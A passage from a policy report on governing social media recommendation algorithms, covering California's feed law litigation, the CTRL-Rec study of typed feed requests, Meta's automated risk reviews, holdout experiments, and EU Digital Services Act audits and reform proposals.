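The companies objected that their engineers make expressive decisions throughout, including the decision to aim for engagement, and that moderation and personalisation are too entangled to separate. Davila thought he could separate them, because the systems first remove forbidden posts and then rank the rest. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) sides with the companies on this point, arguing in a commentary that feeds "inextricably blend" value judgements with predictions of what users want.

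A mirror is a poor comparison for a ranking score because a mirror has no adjustable weights. Raising the weight on comments can reverse the order of two posts even when the user and every prediction about her stay the same. Davila's conclusion may still hold without the comparison. A casino's choice of odds for its slot machines affects everyone who plays but doesn't express an opinion. Choosing a weight of 15 for comments could likewise be open to moral criticism without being speech.

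The two processes are harder to separate than he suggests, because although removal comes before ranking, demotions and quality ratings change the ranking score itself. The reasoning also gives the strongest speech claim to companies that rank by their own view of quality, as LinkedIn partly does when it looks for "knowledge and advice". Feeds that rank only by predicted behaviour would then be the easiest for a state to restrict, which may be a reasonable result.

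The companies also claimed that the law violates young users' right to receive information, because nobody can find everything they might want by searching. Davila replied that the posts remain available. Meta says the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026).

The ruling was preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. All three companies appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to suspend the rules in the meantime because the companies had not shown that complying would do them irreparable harm. In October, California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), and the appeal is pending.

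California has passed a second law, AB 1709, which bars platforms from offering addictive design features to anyone under 16. The bill began as a complete ban on social media for young people, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied to change it. The same three companies sued over AB 1709 on 4 November.

### Asking for posts in plain words

The Dutch and Californian switches make people accept a company's ranking or give up personalisation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a finer control, in which a user types a request such as "Never recommend me war movies" and the system adds it to the ranking score:

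score = usual score + control weight × fit with the request

A language model could judge how well each item fits, but with a billion videos it would have to make a billion judgements for every request. CTRL-Rec avoids this by training a faster model to imitate the language model:

1. One language model writes a wide range of requests, using real people's film ratings as a starting point.
2. Another scores how well randomly chosen films match them, which produces 220,000 training examples.
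3. Training adjusts two embedding models, one for the user and request and the other for the film, until the inner product of their outputs comes close to those scores.
4. The system calculates the films' embeddings in advance. A new request then needs only one new embedding, which the system compares with all the films at once.

This is the same two-tower design that Instagram uses to retrieve posts for Explore, so a request can bring in items the usual system would never have fetched.

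The researchers tested CTRL-Rec on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using typed requests and filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using only the filters.

| Measure | With typed requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
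| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% |
| Films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that control did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest fall. The participants were also film enthusiasts, and choosing a film for the evening is more deliberate than scrolling. One participant saw a limit to the value of control and kept her request vague, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

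In this test, the request almost completely determined the results. The system combined a ranking based on the request with its usual ranking and gave the request a weight of 0.995, so one place in the request ranking counted as much as about 199 places in the usual one. That is harmless with films, but on a social network the usual score may include a prediction that a post breaks the rules, and a request with this much weight would nearly cancel the prediction's effect. A platform would have to apply its safety rules separately.

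CTRL-Rec evaluates items one at a time, so it cannot follow an instruction about the whole feed, such as making half of it comedy. A teenager could use it to ask for no dieting videos, but not to limit them to one in 20.

Existing social networks give users limited control over their feeds. X lets users choose between its default feed and a chronological one, and Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram can now make a similar choice that stays in place. TikTok lets people filter out keywords and hashtags. Bluesky allows custom feeds, and Carroll and colleagues cite researchers who used language models to help people create them. Those researchers concluded that people need to make small changes to a feed while they read it, rather than design it as a separate task.

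### How many people use the controls

Platforms publish few figures on how people use feed controls. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use controls such as "see less often" buttons, and that these buttons often don't work when people use them. Evidence from TikTok fits both findings. At most about 6% of its users in the EU use its filters, and tapping "not interested" has only a short-lived effect.

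People seem to use feed controls more when they are simple and visible. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed, which is a tab next to the default one. The participants were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among all users may be lower.

Low use of a control is hard to interpret. People may be content with their feeds, they may not know the control exists, or they may have tried it and seen no change. In August 2025, the European Commission lacked figures on how often people switch to a feed without profiling, and it invited bids for research that would include this question.

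Fabbri reports that about 4% of Facebook and Instagram users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs. If Meta chose those users at random, it could compare the share of people who used the feed without profiling under the old and new interfaces. The difference would show how much of the earlier low use came from hiding the switch and resetting it.

### Who answers for the default

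A company that offers a filter can use it as an excuse by telling a distressed user that she should have turned it on, a danger Milano and colleagues warned about. The excuse is weakest when the control doesn't work as labelled. A girl who tapped "not interested" on dieting videos isn't at fault if they return a week later.

Defenders of user choice can reply that every default reflects somebody's judgement, so it is better to let people replace the company's judgement with their own. That is true, but some defaults are still better than others, and the fact that each reflects a judgement strengthens the case for holding the company responsible for the one it picks. If 95% of people never change the settings, the default determines the feed they get.

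Moehring and colleagues combine the two approaches. They would require platforms to offer several recommenders, including at least one designed for users' long-term benefit, and to follow what people say they want to see or block. A company that did this would still be responsible for most of what its users see, but the minority who disagreed with its judgement could opt out of the default feed and stay on the platform.

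SB 976 also protects children by default, and a parent has to act to remove that protection. This suits families where nobody has time to study the settings. It works less well after a parent consents, because the platform can then rank by engagement as before, for an hour a day or whatever longer period the parent allows, and the parent has no control over the ranking weights.

Letting users choose their feed also does nothing for people outside it. The Twitter audit found that ranking posts by what users say they want can leave about as many attacks on the other side in their feeds. To reduce those attacks, a platform has to change the ranking that everyone shares or the rules that apply to every feed.

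## How companies review changes to their ranking

Most people never change their settings, so their feeds depend on which changes the company decides to release. According to Moehring and colleagues, a platform may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year and make dozens or hundreds of changes to its recommendation algorithms. Companies have published a good deal about how they test these changes, but very little about who approves them.

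### From proposal to release

Engineers might propose giving predicted watch time more weight. They would first test this offline on past data, as Instagram does. If the estimates looked good, the company would run an A/B test on a random share of users and check the results against its goal and its guardrail metrics. Privacy and safety staff might review the change, and a product leader would decide whether to release it. After a release, the company might keep some users on the old version for months.

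Companies usually describe only one step of their review at a time, and the order of the steps can differ. Meta's risk review now starts while engineers are still writing code, before any live test, so reviewers at that stage cannot know how users will react.

Suppose the A/B test finds that the change raises time spent by 1% and reports of unwanted content by 2%. If 100 million people each spend half an hour a day on the platform and together file a million reports a day, the change adds 500,000 hours and 20,000 reports daily. Whether the company releases the change depends on its rules.

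| Limit on the rise in reports | Who may waive it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, set by the team proposing the change | No waiver needed | Released |
| 1%, set by safety staff | A product leader whose own target is time spent | Probably released |
| 1%, set by safety staff | Only the head of safety | Probably blocked or revised |

Whether a change passes review can also depend on which measure the company uses. If total reports rise by 2% but people spend 1% longer on the platform, reports per hour rise by only 0.99%, which is just inside a 1% limit.

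Reports are also rare, so a small test measures them imprecisely. With about 12,000 reports in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 4.5%. This change passes if the company blocks only changes that clearly increase reports, but fails if the team has to show that the increase is below 1%. Under the first rule, a company could set a strict limit and still rarely block anything, because its tests were too small to show a clear increase.

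Meta's software for tuning Explore accepts such limits, but the company does not say in its description of the software who chooses them or who can make exceptions. Leaks and lawsuits have revealed two such decisions, TikTok's 5% limit on lost time and Zuckerberg's refusal to accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", and both protected engagement. These cases may be unrepresentative, since employees and plaintiffs tend to publicise the decisions they object to.

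### A year of fewer notifications

Meta's data scientists ran an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications, according to a post of theirs quoted in *Notifications* (2023). Use fell at first, but the team had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more. The data scientists also reported higher satisfaction. They thought that people who were interrupted less had begun to open the app more often on their own.

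Many experiments on platforms last only days or weeks. A two-week version of this experiment would have looked like a failure, and a team judged on quarterly figures would have had good reason to stop it. Facebook's quality signals and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also reduced use before increasing it. Short tests can also make bad changes look good. For example, extra notifications might increase visits for two weeks, before people learned to ignore them or switched them off.

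Longer tests do not help with every change. The notification experiment ended well for Meta because use eventually rose. If fewer notifications had helped people sleep but permanently cut use by 1%, a year-long test would have measured the loss more accurately. A company that judged the change only by use would have rejected it with more confidence.

Instagram reduced its notifications by a different method, choosing them by their estimated effect on behaviour instead of by predicted clicks (Meta, 2022). A model that predicts clicks selects people who are likely to tap a notification, including many who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose a notification raises one person's chance of visiting from 88% to 90%, and another's from 10% to 30%. A click model would select the first person, although the notification makes far more difference to the second. Meta reports that Instagram sent substantially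 fewer notifications than with the click model, and that engagement did not decline. The company had little to lose, because the notifications it dropped were bringing in few extra visits.

### Comparison groups that last for years

A holdout group is a set of users whom a company exempts from product changes for a fixed period, so that it can compare them with everyone else. Holdout groups can reveal harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a company allows each change to raise reports of unwanted content by up to 1%, and in one year it releases 12 changes that each raise them by 0.9%. Every change passes, but reports rise by 11% in total. To see the whole increase, the company would have to compare its users with people who had received none of the 12 changes.

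Some holdout groups have lasted for years. Twitter kept one without personalised feeds, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* studies a random group of Facebook users who saw no adverts in their feeds, in an experiment registered as starting in 2013. The researchers offered people with and without adverts money to deactivate their accounts, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. Meta gave up advertising revenue from some of its users for years, so cost alone seems a weak reason not to spend a year comparing two versions of a ranking system.

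Most people never learn that they are in a holdout group, and companies rarely publish the results. This secrecy is hardest to defend when the company is withholding a safeguard, as TikTok reportedly did with changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Holdout groups, like ordinary A/B tests, also fail to measure how creators respond to a new ranking.

### Automated risk review at Meta

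An A/B test may miss a privacy violation or a danger to a small number of children, so Meta also reviews new features for such risks. Until 2025, people carried out almost all of these reviews, and a product team needed their approval before sending an update to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, revealed a plan to automate up to 90% of the reviews.

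Under Meta's plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team now decides whether to request a human review. The plan covers critical updates to Meta's algorithms, and according to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of youth risk and violent content.

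Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff the aim was to "simplify decision-making". Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. It also said experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people kept checking the system.

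Some current and former employees objected. One former executive said launching more products with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and in what context.

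Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, rejected NPR's account, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software applies them and refers anything they don't cover to a person. The two accounts are more compatible than he suggested, because people can write all the rules and Meta can still release most projects without anyone considering what is unusual about each one.

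Written rules work less well for ranking than for questions such as how long to keep a user's data, because the harm from ranking may depend on how thousands of permitted posts add up in one person's feed. A questionnaire can record that a change gives watch time more weight, but nobody will learn from it that some teenagers will see far more dieting videos unless someone has thought to ask.

Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation on 23 October 2025. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 and quotes Protti's explanation that, with more automation, "we don't need as many roles". Protti (March 2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was doing the first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and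 concentrated on new and difficult problems. He said the goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". Under the 2025 documents, decisions for European users stayed with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

Protti says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, but he does not say how often the system misses a serious risk. If it handled 27,000 reviews and missed a serious risk in 1% of them, 270 risky projects would go ahead. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so Meta would need to compare their error rate with the system's. It could have experts review a random sample of projects without seeing the system's decisions, and publish how often the experts disagreed with the system.

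### Eligibility rules and published explanations

Some platforms have stricter rules for what they may recommend than for what people may post. YouTube similarly demotes borderline videos. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. Such rules can hold back a post regardless of how much engagement it would bring. But they apply to individual posts, so a company can still release a ranking change that keeps people watching longer, as long as it recommends only eligible material.

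*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI Consulting, X's first auditor under the Digital Services Act, faulted how X assessed a policy that leaves more borderline posts up. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, although leaving those posts up may also create risk. FTI expected X to assess both effects.

Platforms also publish explanations of their ranking. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists predictions, such as how likely someone is to want a notification, and the signals behind them, such as how many similar notifications that person has clicked. It doesn't show how much each prediction counts. When Moehring and colleagues examined explanations published under the Digital Services Act, only TikTok and Snap had disclosed anything about how heavily they weighted signals, and both gave engagement the most weight. None of the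 platforms disclosed the metrics they used to judge their systems or the teams that built them. X has since published its scoring weights.

The Act requires these explanations to be in "plain and intelligible language", but platforms can interpret that differently. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Pinterest's standard is to avoid acronyms and technical terms, while TikTok's is to write for people with varying technical skills. Explanations can also be false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers created TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

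### Risk reports and the duty to assess changes in advance

The yearly risk reports required by the Act cover harm more directly, but outsiders still have trouble checking them. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed what platforms wrote about risks to public debate. Platforms listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures, amplification rates or comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The groups concluded that recommender systems were the hardest part to assess. TikTok's single rating for several different risks is also hard for outsiders to check.

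A platform must also assess risks before it releases any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Albert cites TikTok Lite Rewards, a programme that TikTok withdrew from the EU, as an example of what can happen when a company skips this step. The duty could in principle stop a profitable change before it reached any users.

However, nobody has settled what counts as critical. In the first year, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment, but did not propose a threshold. A company would probably not consider a 1% rise in time spent critical. If it judged each change separately, a year of such changes could escape assessment.

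### What the yearly audits found

Under Article 37 of the Act, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company then has a month to respond to any recommendations and must give reasons for rejecting any of them.

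Nineteen providers published their first audits at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Meta (2024) says it assigned more than 40 people to support its audit, and that they spent over 20,000 hours on it. Solarova and colleagues compared how four of the first reports covered Article 27(3), which gives users the right to choose between ranking options. The table shows their findings alongside the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, which Albert reviewed, and adds X's two audits.

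| Platform | Auditor | Choice of ranking | Assessing and reducing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, first audit | EY | Positive | No opinion |
| YouTube, first audit | EY | Positive | Positive, in some cases with comments |
| TikTok, first audit | KPMG | Negative | No opinion |
| X, first audit | FTI | Not among the reports compared | Negative on two main duties |
| X, second audit | BDO | Positive | No opinion on the main duties |

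KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, saying it could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether choosing an option had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period. EY reported that YouTube's options did influence its recommendations, but did not measure by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that people could find the option and change it. TikTok's negative conclusion therefore doesn't mean that its controls were worse. Solarova and colleagues observe that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence gave the harsher conclusion.

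In an audit covering a period that ended in June 2024, EY found that Meta's options were "directly and easily accessible". In October 2025, the Amsterdam court found the opposite about Meta's feed without profiling. Meta may have changed the design in between, but an auditor who confirmed only that the option existed could also have missed how hard it was to find and keep switched on.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which covers August 2024 to June 2025, reaches positive conclusions on all the duties specific to recommender systems. These duties include explaining the main criteria, giving reasons for their relative importance and offering a feed without profiling. BDO based its conclusions mostly on questioning staff, reading X's documents and looking at the interface, where it confirmed that people could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. These procedures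 would not show whether X's ranking made anyone angrier or less well informed.

BDO gave no opinion on how well X assessed and reduced its risks, because the European Commission was already investigating the company. Several large audit firms follow industry guidance to withhold conclusions in many such cases, since the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. X's previous auditor, FTI, had not followed that guidance, and criticised how X assessed the influence of its recommender system. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty, and then hired BDO. The Act allows a company to change auditors, but X replaced a critical firm with one that was likely to withhold judgement.

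The overall grades are not very informative either. BDO graded X "negative" because it could not test ten provisions. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google complains that all five of its audited services were also graded "negative", although they met 331 of 352 obligations. The complaint is reasonable, because one failed obligation is enough for a "negative" grade, so a missing translation can produce the same grade as a dangerous recommender. YouTube, for example, failed one duty because 24 of its 33 sets of terms were not available in every official EU language. Counting the obligations met is no better as a guide to safety, because it gives each one equal weight.

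KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, reports that positive conclusions across the industry rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The published shares add to 100%, so they apparently exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If so, the figures would have improved when BDO gave no opinion on duties where FTI had reached negative conclusions, even if X had changed nothing.

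| Practice | Can it stop a profitable change? | Can outsiders check it? | What does it measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with guardrails | Yes, unless someone waives the limit | Rarely | Mostly activity, and any harm the company counts |
| Meta's risk review | Yes, if it sets a requirement the team cannot meet | No | Harm that reviewers or rules anticipate |
| Holdout group | Only after release | Only if the company publishes the results | Activity, and sometimes satisfaction or harm |
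| Eligibility rules | No, but they can hold back a profitable post | Partly, with test accounts | Types of content |
| Published explanations | No | Partly | Neither activity nor harm |
| Risk reports | Rarely, except through the duty to assess critical changes | They can read the ratings but seldom the data | Risks as the company rates them |
| Yearly audits | No, but a regulator may act on them | They can read the conclusions but not all the evidence | Mostly procedures |

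Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which simulated users behave in a set way while auditors record what the platform recommends. An auditor could switch off profiling on one of two matching accounts and measure how far their feeds diverged. Repeating the test each month would also show whether the option to switch off profiling still worked after updates. Like the earlier tests with automated accounts, these would show what a platform recommends but not how those recommendations affect people.

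### The "Better Feeds" proposals

In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues propose that each platform be required to start a new holdout group every year and keep that group's version of the product unchanged for at least 12 months. The platform would publish how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, along with their survey responses and their results on measures of well-being or harm. It could still give the holdout group changes meant purely to prevent immediate harm, such as a reduction in content likely to worsen eating disorders.

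An independent auditor would check the comparison with the holdout group, partly because a company could manipulate it. If engineers stopped retraining the models that served the holdout group, that group's feed would get steadily worse and the new ranking would seem better than it was. The auditor would also check that the people in the group resembled other users.

This system would not prevent the release of the change in the example, which raised time spent by 1% and reports by 2%. The company would have to publish the combined effect of that year's changes, and might avoid harmful ones because it expected a bad result. The published figures would not show which change was responsible, since the groups would differ by dozens or hundreds of changes. The surveys and measures of harm would matter most, because return visits are an ambiguous sign of benefit. The proposal lets each platform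 define the harms it measures.

Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users, and which metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design recommender systems. Employees' pay may depend on those metrics. If a team's targets covered only time spent and return visits, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the team gave much weight to a 2% rise in reports. A company could publish one set of targets and reward people for another, so auditors would need access to the targets it actually uses.

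Platforms would also disclose their data sources and roughly how much weight each part of the ranking score carries. To protect trade secrets, they would sort the weights into four groups by size instead of publishing exact numbers. Outsiders could then see that comments were in the top quarter and likes in the bottom one, but not whether a comment counted for three likes or 30. That ratio can determine which post comes first, as in the earlier example of the parking post.

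These proposals account for American limits on what a government can make companies say. For other countries, Moehring and colleagues also propose that platforms continuously publish samples of their most widely seen public posts and of what people see in a typical session. Researchers could use the samples to check companies' claims about common kinds of content, but the samples might miss rare, serious material. Platforms would also have to measure and disclose the harm their recommender systems do to people at particular risk, so an average across all users would not be enough.
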